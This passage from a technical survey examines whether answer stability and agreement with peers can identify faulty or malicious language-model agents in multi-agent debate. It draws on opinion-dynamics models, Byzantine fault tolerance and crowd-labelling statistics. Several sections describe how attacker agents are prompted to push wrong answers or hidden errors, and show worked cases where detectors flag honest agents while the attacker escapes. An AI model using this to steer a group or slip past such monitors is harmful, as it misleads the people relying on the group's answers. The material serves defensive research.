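# Answer stability and agreement with peers as signs of unreliable language-model agents in multi-agent debate

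## Debate between agents and the two signals

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer one question together. Each agent, one running instance of a model, first answers alone. It then reads what other agents wrote and answers again. After a few rounds, a vote or a judge decides the group's answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with the ChatGPT of the time in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Three agents debating for two rounds got 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0% for one agent alone and 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that never read each other's work.

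All this assumes that every agent in the group is working towards the right answer, which is less certain when the agents come from different sources. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a group whose agents come from several companies, where nobody controls all of them and some may be bad. Whoever runs such a group may have no way to look inside the models, but they can read the transcript. Two measures from it take very little computation: how closely an agent sticks to its first answer, and how much it agrees with the agents it exchanges messages with. Honest agents also change their answers and disagree with others, so it is an open question when these measures identify the bad agents and when they flag other agents instead.

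### How a debate runs

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, define the procedure formally. In round 0, every agent receives only the question and responds with reasoning and an answer. This initial answer is the only one it gives without seeing the other agents' responses. In each later round, from 1 to T, the agent receives the question, its own previous response and the others' previous responses, and is asked to examine these solutions and give an updated answer. If the responses are too long for the model's input, another model call summarises them first. After round T, the most common answer becomes the final answer of the debate. Wynn and colleagues set T to 2. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses one initial answer and two revisions, but numbers the rounds from 1.

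Studies differ in what they let an agent read. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses one prompt that lists only the answers of four peers and another that adds their reasoning. An agent that sees only the answers has little to judge them by except how many peers gave each one. In *Relational Priors*, the agent also keeps its whole dialogue history, so it can still see its initial answer.

Du and colleagues print a debate between two honest agents in which one changes its answer twice. The agents are asked how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 2 answers 595, which is correct, and keeps that answer throughout. Agent 1 first answers 225 after some confused algebra, revises to 560 after reading agent 2's solution, and accepts 595 after reading it again.

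"Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate" found that its models were generally "agreeable" and suggested that instruction tuning or training on human feedback might be the reason. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Designers therefore initially wanted agents to hold on to their answers more, although a defence may treat the same behaviour as a sign of unreliability.

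### Who counts as a neighbour

An agent in a debate may read messages from only some of the other agents. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes the network as a directed graph, in which an edge from agent u to agent v means that u can send messages to v. An agent's neighbours are the agents whose messages it receives.

In a fully connected group of n agents, each agent has n − 1 neighbours. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and the centre is each outer agent's only neighbour. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses a one-way star, in which a representative agent reads the opinions of five peers and makes the decision.

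In a sparse network, each agent has only a few neighbours. The usual small example is a ring of four, where each agent reads the answers of the two beside it. *Debate or Vote* (2025) analyses a ring where only agent 1 starts with the right answer. Under the paper's model of belief updating, agents 1, 2 and 4 have a 2/5 chance of answering correctly in the next round. Agent 3, which is opposite agent 1 and has not yet seen the right answer, has a 1/5 chance. Neighbours can also change between rounds, as in one scheme from *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) that draws k distinct peers afresh for every agent in every round.

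The shape of the network affects security as well as cost. *BlindGuard* (2025) notes that an attacker on the outside of a star network needs to convince only the central agent, which then passes the misleading content to everyone. The same paper reports that its detector wrongly flagged a benign central agent. When Huang and colleagues put one bad agent into systems of three shapes, performance fell by 23.7% where messages ran one way down a line, 10.5% where all agents talked to each other as equals, and 5.5% where a higher-level agent compared the work of those below. Several of these systems are coding teams with fixed roles, so the figures apply only loosely to debate.

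### Faulty and malicious agents

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the rules but get things wrong, from malicious agents, which try to make the group decide wrongly. It calls both "Byzantine", a term from fault-tolerance theory. Under its definition, a malicious agent may do anything, including telling different neighbours different things. It treats faulty agents as Byzantine only temporarily, because reading better answers may correct them. The receiving agents cannot tell from a single wrong message which kind of agent sent it.

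The simplest way to get faulty agents for an experiment is to use a weaker model. Lee and colleagues ran groups of seven, with four strong honest agents, two weak agents standing in for faulty ones, and one adversary. On mathematics problems, the strong model was GPT-4o-mini and the weak one was GPT-3.5-turbo.

Huang and colleagues built two tools that give more control. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's profile, the standing instructions that define its role. A language model extracts the task from the profile, lists ways to introduce errors that other agents would be unlikely to notice, and writes a new profile that includes those errors but otherwise preserves the agent's function. Because the number of errors such an agent will make can't be predicted, AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages instead. It selects each message with a set probability (1.0 by default)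 and has a language model replace a fixed share of the message's lines or sentences (0.2 by default) with wrong ones. Huang and colleagues call the results of both tools faulty agents, although an agent instructed to hide its errors closely resembles a malicious one.

The two tools produce different behaviour. With GPT-3.5, AutoTransform lowered the systems' performance by 11.42 points and AutoInject by 12.12; with GPT-4o, the drops were 18.22 and 11.28. Huang and colleagues explain this partly by the transformed GPT-3.5 agents losing track of their instructions as the conversation grew and starting to obey other agents' requests to fix the mistakes. Such an agent drifts back towards the right answer and looks like an honest agent that has learned something.

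Experimenters mostly create malicious agents by prompting them. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) first computes a plausible wrong answer by altering the correct one, then instructs the attacker to commit to it, argue for it briefly and avoid hedging. The study uses a model as an attacker only once it reliably gives a wrong answer in round 0. Such an attacker should hardly ever change its answer, because it has been told to keep it. In *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026), attackers begin as ordinary agents and turn malicious without warning in the third or fourth of four rounds, so they have an honest initial answer to depart from. Tests of an answer-stability signal should therefore give opposite results on these two kinds of attacker, regardless of how good the signal is.

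### Self-stability and neighbour agreement

Write $a_i^{(t)}$ for the answer of agent i in round t. Self-stability is the share of later rounds in which the agent repeats its initial answer:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{(t)} = a_i^{(0)}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they do not. Open-ended responses have no option letter to compare, so a defender can turn each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and measure how close the later embeddings are to the first. Fan and colleagues compute both forms under the name "persistence", one for the answer and one for the accompanying analysis. An agent that keeps its answer but finds a new argument for it scores high on answer persistence and lower on analysis persistence.

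Neighbour agreement in round t is the share of an agent's neighbours that give the same answer as it does in that round. With $\mathcal{N}_i$ for the set of neighbours,

$$G_i^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\mathbf{1}\left[a_j^{(t)} = a_i^{(t)}\right]$$

and the mean over all rounds, 0 to T, gives one number per agent. In a fully connected group this number has a very plain meaning. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* defines $p_t(y)$ as the fraction of all agents that give answer y in round t. If agent i gives answer y, its neighbour agreement is $(n\,p_t(y) - 1)/(n - 1)$, the same for everyone who gave y. The signal is a measure of how popular an answer is, and it holds no information about the agent beyond that.

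*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) applies the same idea to text. It compares the embeddings of all responses by cosine similarity and scores each response by its similarity to its m − f − 2 closest matches, where m is the number of responses and f is the number of malicious responses the method allows for. With five agents and one attacker, each response is scored against its two closest matches. A manager agent then adopts the response with the highest score. The paper states that the method depends on most agents being benign and on benign responses resembling each other.

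### A worked example with five agents

Suppose five agents answer a question whose right answer is A, in a fully connected debate with two revisions. Agents 1 to 4 are honest, and agent 5 is an attacker that answers B every time. Agents 1 and 2 answer A throughout. Agent 3 starts with A but switches to B under the others' influence. Agent 4 starts with a wrong answer and corrects it to A.

| Agent | Answers in rounds 0, 1, 2 | Self-stability | Mean neighbour agreement |
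|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | A, A, A | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2, honest | A, A, A | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, honest, misled | A, B, B | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4, honest, corrected | B, A, A | 0 | 0.42 |
| 5, attacker | B, B, B | 1 | 0.25 |

The last column gives the fraction of an agent's neighbours that share its answer, averaged over the three rounds. For agent 4, only agent 5 among its four neighbours shares its answer in round 0, so the fraction is 0.25. Both agents 1 and 2 share its answer in each of rounds 1 and 2, so the fraction is 0.50 each time and the mean is 0.42.

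A rule that flags agents that change their answers catches agents 3 and 4 but misses the attacker, agent 5. The opposite rule, which flags agents that never change their answers, catches agent 5 but also flags agents 1 and 2, which were right throughout. No self-stability threshold can separate the attacker from agents 1 and 2, because all three have the same self-stability.

Neighbour agreement looks much better here because it gives the attacker the lowest score, but this result depends on which other agents are wrong. Suppose agent 2, which is honest, is also misled and answers A, B, B. Agent 4 now has the lowest score, at 0.25, followed by agent 1 at 0.33, even though they are the two agents that end with the right answer. The attacker's score rises to 0.42.

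It also depends on the wiring. Keep the answers in the table as they are and seat the agents in a ring, in numerical order, with agent 5 next to agent 1. Agents 3, 4 and 5 now tie at 0.17, so the misled agent, the corrected agent and the attacker are indistinguishable. Put the attacker at the centre of a star instead, and agents 1 and 2 drop to zero, since their only neighbour is the attacker and they never agree with it. The attacker itself keeps its 0.25. (In a real debate the agents in a ring or a star would read different messages and might answer differently; holding the answers fixed isolates the arithmetic.)

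### Acting on a signal

A defender can use an agent's score in three ways. The most drastic is to remove the agent. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) isolates a flagged agent from the collaboration. It also tests a milder approach, in which the system restates the agent's role and task over several turns of dialogue to try to keep whatever the agent can still contribute.

A second use is to keep the agent in the debate but give its vote less weight. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a system that learns a credibility score between 0 and 1 for each agent from earlier questions and uses it when combining the agents' outputs. Trust weights can also be shown to the agents themselves. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which also models stubborn agents formally, the system prompt lists a weight for each agent and tells the agent reading it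 to follow the most trusted agents rather than the majority.

The remaining option is to hide an agent's messages from some or all of its neighbours. *CortexDebate* (2025) computes a weight for every edge in every round and cuts the edges with low weights, so each agent reads only some of its peers. Lee and colleagues have each receiver score its neighbours' responses and its own, then discard the worst of those that score below its own, up to a set number. Hiding messages can stop agent 3 from reading agent 5 before agent 3 changes its answer, whereas weighting the final vote can only limit the damage afterwards. However, the defender has to decide what to hide after a round or two, when self-stability is based on one comparison or none.

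Fan and colleagues, whose system both hides messages and weights votes, show under their assumptions that wrongly keeping a bad agent does limited harm, because it must still compete with better agents for a limited number of connections. Wrongly excluding a useful agent does more harm, because no later step can recover what it would have contributed. By that reasoning, flagging agent 4 is a more serious error than it looks.

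### Measuring success

The detection rate is the share of bad agents that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest agents that it flags. In the table above, the rule against instability flags none of the bad agents and two of the four honest ones, so its detection rate is zero and its false alarm rate is 50%.

Both rates depend on the threshold, so papers usually also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad agent gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5, while a value below 0.5 means that honest agents tend to get the higher scores. Treating low self-stability as suspicious gives 0.25 in the example, because the attacker ties with agents 1 and 2 and ranks below agents 3 and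 4. Treating low neighbour agreement as suspicious gives 1, which falls to 0.75 in the ring and to 0.5 when agent 2 is misled too.

Published detectors can also have an AUROC near 0.5, the level of random guessing. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) reran two detectors that learn without labelled attacks, BlindGuard and XG-Guard, on chain, tree and star networks, and their AUROC values ranged from 0.439 to 0.519.

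The test set-up can also make a detector look better than it is. *SAIGuard* (2026) uses eight agents with three attacks among them, an initial round and three rounds of communication. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) always labels the three agents with the highest suspicion scores as attackers. This suits a group with three attackers, but it guarantees at least two false alarms in a group with one attacker and three in a group with none.

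Attack success rate should mean the share of questions on which the attacker gets the outcome it wants, but not all papers use it that way. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding* defines it as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly after a given number of rounds, so this rate can rise while the group's final answer stays correct.

The operator ultimately cares about group accuracy, the share of questions that the group gets right, but it is a poor guide to whether a detector works. If the defender in the example removes agents 3 and 4, the remaining agents vote two to one for A, so the group is right even though the detector has removed two honest agents and kept the attacker. Huang and colleagues also found settings where injecting errors improved results, by up to 12.1% for one debate system on a text-evaluation task.

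That caveat applies to Fan and colleagues' comparison of the two signals, which reports only group accuracy. They trained their system on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 2, 3 or 4 attackers among six agents. The full version scored 72.11%, 68.85% and 64.71%. Without persistence, it scored 67.65%, 63.40% and 53.27%. With persistence and the agent's own outputs, but no information about its neighbours, it scored 68.30%, 63.73% and 41.18%. Both kinds of information helped, especially when attackers were in the majority. But these attackers switched sides late in the debate. An attacker that gives its honest answer for two rounds and a different one for the last two has a self-stability of 1/3, well below agent 5's score of 1 in the example.

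## What theory predicts about stubborn and dissenting agents

In Fan and colleagues' test, the attackers changed sides late in the debate, so an agent that kept its answer was probably honest. If an attacker never changes its answer, the changes to watch are those of the honest agents around it. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a sociological model of such changes in 1990. It describes how people revise their opinions in a discussion, and several recent papers fit it to language models.

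### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

The model follows beliefs, not answers. An agent's belief in round t, $b_i(t)$, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* writes the change from one round to the next as

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij} b_j(t)$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's prior belief, which it holds before hearing from anyone. Its stubbornness $\gamma_i$ is the share of its new belief that comes directly from this prior. Of the remainder, a fraction $\alpha_i$ comes from the agent's own previous belief and the rest from its neighbours' previous beliefs. The trust weights $w_{ij}$, which add up to 1, divide the neighbours' share among them. For example, an agent with $\gamma_i = 0.2$ and $\alpha_i = 0.5$ takes 20% of its new belief from its prior,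 40% from its previous belief and 40% from its neighbours.

If γ is 0 for everyone, the agents only average, and the model reduces to Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, in which a connected group normally reaches consensus. With stubborn agents, the beliefs still settle, but usually at different values. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) shows that this happens if every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one is somewhat stubborn. Each agent's final belief is then a weighted average of the group's initial beliefs. Because the model includes influence but not reasoning, it can't account for an agent that arrives at an answer nobody started with, as one did in the treasure-chest debate when it temporarily answered 560.

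### One attacker against four honest agents

Take a fully connected group of five. Four honest agents start out certain of A, which is correct. The attacker is certain of B and never moves, so its γ is 1. The honest agents have α = 0 and give each of their four neighbours a weight of 1/4. Write x(t) for an honest agent's belief in B. Each honest agent has three honest neighbours at x(t) and one attacker at 1, so

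$$x(t+1) = (1-\gamma)\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}x(t)\right)$$

Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives the value at which the belief settles, $x = (1-\gamma)/(1+3\gamma)$.

| Honest agents' stubbornness γ | Belief in B after 1 revision | After 2 | After 10 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

At γ = 0 the attacker wins completely, although the honest agents outnumber it four to one. Every round they cover a quarter of the remaining distance towards B, and nothing pulls them back. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* states the general result: a single agent that never moves brings every agreeable agent connected to it round to its own opinion. The weight that the others give it only changes how long this takes. (The paper's own formula for a fully connected group lets each agent count itself among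 those it averages, which gives slightly lower values, 0.44 and 0.17 in place of 0.5 and 0.2.)

However, even the most agreeable honest agents still lean towards A after two revisions, the usual length of a debate, and switch to B only in the third. Slight stubbornness can also prevent the takeover. With n honest agents, the final belief in B stays below one half as long as γ is above 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 here and 0.1 in a group of ten.

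The attacker's belief does not move in any row of the table, while the honest agents' beliefs move by 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The attacker is therefore always the most stable agent, and drift in an agent's belief is a sign that the attacker has influenced it.

Flagging the most stable agent works only when the honest agents are easily swayed. At γ = 0.5, the honest agents' belief in B never exceeds 0.2, so they answer A in every round. This stubbornness protects the group, but it also gives the honest agents a self-stability of 1, the same as the attacker's, so stability no longer distinguishes the attacker from them.

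Neighbour agreement, by contrast, distinguishes the attacker from the honest agents only in the early rounds. At γ = 0, the attacker agrees with nobody in rounds 0 to 2, while each honest agent agrees with three of its four neighbours. From round 3 on, all five agents answer B, so each agrees with all four neighbours.

Suppose the agents differ in γ, with agent 1 at 0.5 and the other three honest agents at 0. Agent 1's belief in B settles at 0.38 and theirs at 0.69, so agent 1 is the only agent answering A and agrees with none of its neighbours. Its belief has also moved less than any other agent's except the attacker's, so both signals mark it as unreliable. If the defender responds by hiding agent 1's messages from the other honest agents, their belief in B rises from 0.69 to 1, because only those messages were keeping it below 1.

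Stubbornness is also hard to judge from a short transcript because high α and high γ have similar effects at first. If all four honest agents have α = 0.8 and γ = 0, their belief in B is only 0.10 after two revisions, lower than the 0.17 of agents with α = 0 and γ = 0.5. But the agents with high α are only changing slowly, and their belief in B will approach 1, while that of the agents with high γ will approach 0.2.

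The attacker's effect also depends on its position. At the centre of a star, it moves the honest agents' belief in B to 1 − γ, or 0.8 for γ = 0.2. On the outside, it moves the honest centre's belief to 0.38 and the other outer agents' belief to 0.31. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested the predicted order on groups of six language-model agents, using questions that all honest agents answered correctly without an attacker. It measured how often honest agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one once an attacker joined. The rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the centre, 0.33 in a fully connected group and 0.24 with the attacker on the outside.

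### How well the model fits language models

The predicted order was correct, which is encouraging, but a different model could predict the same order. The paper also fits the equation to the agents' answers. In each of ten rounds, every agent reports a probability for each of five options. The agents never see the equation, which is fitted afterwards using the values of γ, α and w that minimise the squared error. The tests used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool.

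The measure of fit, R², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average. Averaged over networks and prompts, R² ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 across models and tasks when the fit used all the rounds, and from 0.766 to 0.968 when rounds 0 to 7 were used to predict rounds 8 to 10. Refitting after each new round improved the predictions, which suggests that the agents' parameters drift as a debate goes on.

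I would not take these numbers as evidence that ordinary debates follow the equation this closely.

 

The prompts gave each agent a level of agreeableness, and their wording nearly dictated the result. Agents at the high level were to shift 70–80% of their belief towards a peer who gave any reasoning at all, and agents at the low level were to keep their numbers the same in nearly every round. Agents that follow these instructions are applying something like the equation, stated in words. Late rounds are also easy to predict if beliefs have already settled, which the paper notes usually happens in under ten rounds.

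In other studies, the fit also varies by language model. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that agents running DeepSeek V3 closely followed both DeGroot's model and Friedkin and Johnsen's, while Mistral Large fitted worst. A smaller Mistral model was also the worst fit in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) computes each agent's belief outside the language model, using an update that is mathematically a Friedkin-Johnsen step, so the equation holds by construction. The paper could still recover the stubbornness it had prescribed from what the agents wrote.

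The strongest evidence against a simple reading of the theory comes from Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines or gun control, assigned each agent a starting stance, and scored the stance of every later post on a numerical scale. They then fitted several models to see which factors improved predictions on new runs. Extending DeGroot's model with attachment to the starting stance made almost no difference, and the weight on that stance was at most 0.04 in all nine combinations of language model and topic. Adding a pull towards one opinion shared by all the agents reduced the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by up to 88%. For Llama 3.1, neighbours had almost no influence on an agent's stance.

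Probine and colleagues caution that this shared pull may partly reflect their prompts and their way of measuring stance, and findings on contested opinions may not carry over to exam questions. Still, the two results can be reconciled. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* allows the prior $s_i$ to include whatever leaning the model acquired in training. When an agent produces its own initial answer, that answer and the trained leaning mostly coincide, so a fit cannot distinguish their effects. Assigning the starting stance separates them, and the trained leaning then has the stronger pull.

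Self-stability assumes that the initial answer is the anchor. If the anchor is instead the model's usual answer, an honest agent whose initial answer was a fluke may drift back to the usual one without any neighbour persuading it. Agents that run the same model will also drift towards the same answer, which raises their agreement whether or not that answer is correct.

### When agreement indicates accuracy

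Linking agreement to accuracy requires a separate argument. Suppose each question has two options, every honest agent is right with probability $p$, and the agents err independently. Two honest agents agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An attacker that always gives the wrong answer agrees with an honest agent only when the honest agent is wrong, which has probability $1 - p$.

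| Honest accuracy p | Agreement with an honest peer | Agreement with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The difference between the two columns is $p(2p - 1)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. Honest agents therefore agree with the attacker more than with each other on questions they mostly get wrong, which are the questions where a group most needs help. On these questions, a detector that flags low agreement will flag the honest agents before the attacker.

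The threshold is lower when questions have more options. With k options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/k, so on five-option questions honest agents with an accuracy of 0.3 would still agree more with each other than with an attacker. But errors on real questions tend to cluster on a tempting wrong option, and an attacker can choose that one. If nearly all errors fall there, the threshold is about one half, as it is with two options.

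The table gives averages over many questions, and a single question is much noisier. Suppose there are four honest agents with p = 0.8 and one attacker. All four honest agents are right 41% of the time, and then the attacker alone has the lowest agreement. In another 41% of cases, exactly one honest agent is wrong and ties with the attacker for lowest agreement. In the remaining 18%, at least two are wrong, so the attacker is in the majority and the honest agents that got it right look like the outliers. A defender can average out this noise by following the same agents over a hundred questions, but not within a single debate.

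All of this applies only to initial answers. Once agents have read each other's messages, their errors are no longer independent. In the γ = 0 example above, every agent's agreement ended at 1.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

Statisticians faced the same problem in medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when the patients' true responses are unknown. Their method estimates the true responses and the error rates together.

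Each rater has a table of error probabilities, which gives the chance of each possible response for each possible true answer. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version of the algorithm, describes two alternating steps. The algorithm estimates how likely each answer is to be true from the responses and the current error tables, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the tables. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

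For two options, a short calculation shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 1 for an agent that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Let $c_{ij}$ be twice the rate at which agents i and j agree, minus 1. If errors are independent, then $c_{ij} = a_i a_j$, and for any three agents

$$a_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Honest agents with p = 0.8 agree on 68% of questions, so each c between them is 0.36. Without an answer key, the formula gives $a = 0.6$ for each honest agent, which corresponds to 80% accuracy. For the attacker, it gives $a = -1$. The method would then use the attacker's answers to find the right ones, because when an agent is always wrong on two-option questions, the right answer is always the option it didn't choose.

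Agreement rates determine only the square of each a, not its sign. Reversing the sign of every a leaves all the agreement rates unchanged, so four agents that are right 80% of the time and one that is always wrong produce the same agreement rates as four agents that are right 20% of the time and one that is always right. Telling these cases apart requires something from outside the data, normally the assumption that most raters do better than chance. When p is 0.3, that assumption is false, and the method estimates accuracy at 70% for the honest agents and 100% for the attacker.

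Correlated errors make the calculation fail in a different way, because it counts all agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the honest agents are still right 80% of the time, but on half the questions they all give the same answer. Their agreement rises from 68% to 84%, and the formula now gives an accuracy of 91%.

That error is fairly harmless because it affects all the honest agents equally. It does more harm when only some of them make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents run the same model and always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. A fourth honest agent runs a different model and is right 90% of the time, independently of the rest. The fifth agent is the attacker. The average neighbour agreement is 0.75 for each of the three copies, 0.46 for the best agent and 0.33 for the attacker. On 36% of questions, the copies are wrong and the best agent is right. The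 attacker then gives the same answer as the copies, so the best agent disagrees with all four others.

Dawid and Skene's method does no better here. Taking the copies' answer as the truth fits the votes better than the real truth does, because it explains why the copies never disagree. The method assigns the copies an accuracy of 100%, the best agent 58% and the attacker 40%. A defender therefore has to measure how strongly real agents' errors depend on one another before trusting an agreement score.

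### The one-third bound

The goal in fault-tolerance theory is only for the honest agents to reach a common decision whatever the others do, not to work out who is accurate. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, with ordinary unsigned messages, such agreement is possible only if fewer than one third of the agents are Byzantine.

An example with three agents shows why. Agent 2 tells agent 1 "A", but agent 3 tells agent 1 that agent 2 told it "B". Either agent 2 gave them different answers or agent 3 is lying about what it heard, and agent 1 can't tell which. With a fourth agent and still only one liar, agent 1 has another report to compare.

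The argument assumes that an agent can tell its neighbours different things. In many debates everyone reads the same transcript, so an agent can't do this, and the requirement is weaker. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, cite the result for broadcast messages. With F bad nodes, some strategy can reach consensus if the network's connectivity, roughly the number of nodes one has to remove to split it, is at least 2F + 1. If the connectivity is 2F or less, the bad nodes can prevent consensus. A fully connected group of five has a connectivity of 4, so it can tolerate one bad node.

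These theorems also assume that honest agents follow the protocol exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models do. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on a number that an honest agent had started with. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. With no attackers, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Merely mentioning in the prompt that there might be Byzantine agents lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

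When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four attackers to eight honest agents, the group succeeded even less often, but it usually ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad value. This is a problem for using neighbour agreement to detect unreliable agents, because honest agents that fail to converge will show low agreement even if nobody is attacking them. The experiments covered one attack strategy and two models from one family, so the exact rates may not carry over to other attacks or models.

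### Dropping the most extreme neighbours

In a simpler classical rule, an agent ignores the neighbours that differ from it most, without needing relayed messages or knowledge of the wider network. LeBlanc and colleagues trace the idea to an algorithm for fully connected networks, in which each node discards the F largest and F smallest values it receives and averages a selection of the rest. In their own version for general networks, Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced or W-MSR, each node compares the values it receives with its own. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* describes the node as removing up to F values strictly above its own and up to F strictly below, then taking a weighted average of what remains.

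Suppose an honest agent's belief in B is 0.10, its honest neighbours are at 0, 0.15 and 0.20, and the attacker is at 1. A plain average of all five is 0.29. With F = 1, the agent drops the attacker's 1 and the honest 0, then averages the rest to get 0.15. This discards the neighbour that was most confident in the right answer, but only for one round and for this receiver, so the mistake has little effect. In the earlier example of four honest agents with γ = 0, the same filter drops the attacker every time, and the honest agents' belief in B stays at 0 instead of rising to 1.

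The filter guarantees that honest agents' values never leave the range in which they began. An attacker can avoid the filter by staying inside that range, but then it can't pull anyone out of it. This is a strong guarantee for sensors that all measure roughly the same temperature, but it may give no protection in a debate, because if even one honest agent starts out certain of B, the range runs from one answer to the other. The filter also works only on values that have an order, which five answer options or a page of reasoning do not. Lee and colleagues' scoring method, Self-Anchored Consensus, avoids this requirement.

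Filtering also requires more connections between agents, and even a well-connected network can fail to reach agreement. For example, in a network of two groups of four agents, each agent might be linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. This network has a connectivity of 4, more than the 3 required for one attacker. If one group is certain of A and the other of B, then with F = 1 each agent ignores the one neighbour that disagrees and never changes its mind, even with no attacker present.

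LeBlanc and colleagues introduced network robustness to address this. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. In the example, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its group, so r is 1. It must be at least F + 1 to keep the filter from freezing two camps in place. Lee and colleagues build their networks to meet this condition, so every agent keeps at least one neighbour after filtering and information from some agent can still reach all the others.

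Among the small networks common in debate, a fully connected group of five is 3-robust, but a ring of four and a star are only 1-robust, which is too low for filtering to protect against even one attacker.

*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) used a computer proof checker on the W-MSR result and found imprecise quantifiers in the main theorem and missing steps in the proof.

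### The assumption of an honest local majority

The one-third bound limits the share of bad agents in the whole group. For filtering, LeBlanc and colleagues also use a local limit, under which no honest agent has more than F bad neighbours. An honest agent with 2F + 1 neighbours then has at least F + 1 honest ones, which is a majority. The defender must choose F in advance, without knowing how many agents are bad. In Lee and colleagues' groups of seven, F was 3, because they counted two weak agents as Byzantine along with the one adversary. That is 43% of the group, above the one-third bound, although the weak agents were following the protocol.

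Even an honest majority helps only if its members are right more often than not, since the filters and the agreement score both favour whatever most neighbours believe. An honest majority in the whole group also does not guarantee one among each agent's neighbours. Suppose ten agents form a ring in which one honest agent has an attacker on each side, and the attackers answer B while everyone else answers A. The attackers make up only 20% of the group, but they are the victim's only neighbours. At first the victim agrees with neither, so its agreement score is 0, the same as the attackers'. With F = 1, it discards one attacker's input and uses the other's, so its belief moves towards B. Once it answers B, it agrees with both neighbours and its score is 1.

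## Why honest agents change their answers

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an honest agent's belief changes only because its neighbours disagree with it. A language model, however, often gives a different answer when asked the same question again, even with no other agent involved. Each such change lowers the agent's self-stability, so it adds to the false alarm rate of any rule that treats changed answers as suspicious.

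### Changes without any peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* measures how common this is. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test. They disagreed on 1,048 of them, even though all five ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Eight of those questions have no second-round data, which leaves 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, each time starting from its initial answer. In the first, it saw only that answer and a request to reconsider. In the second, it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well.

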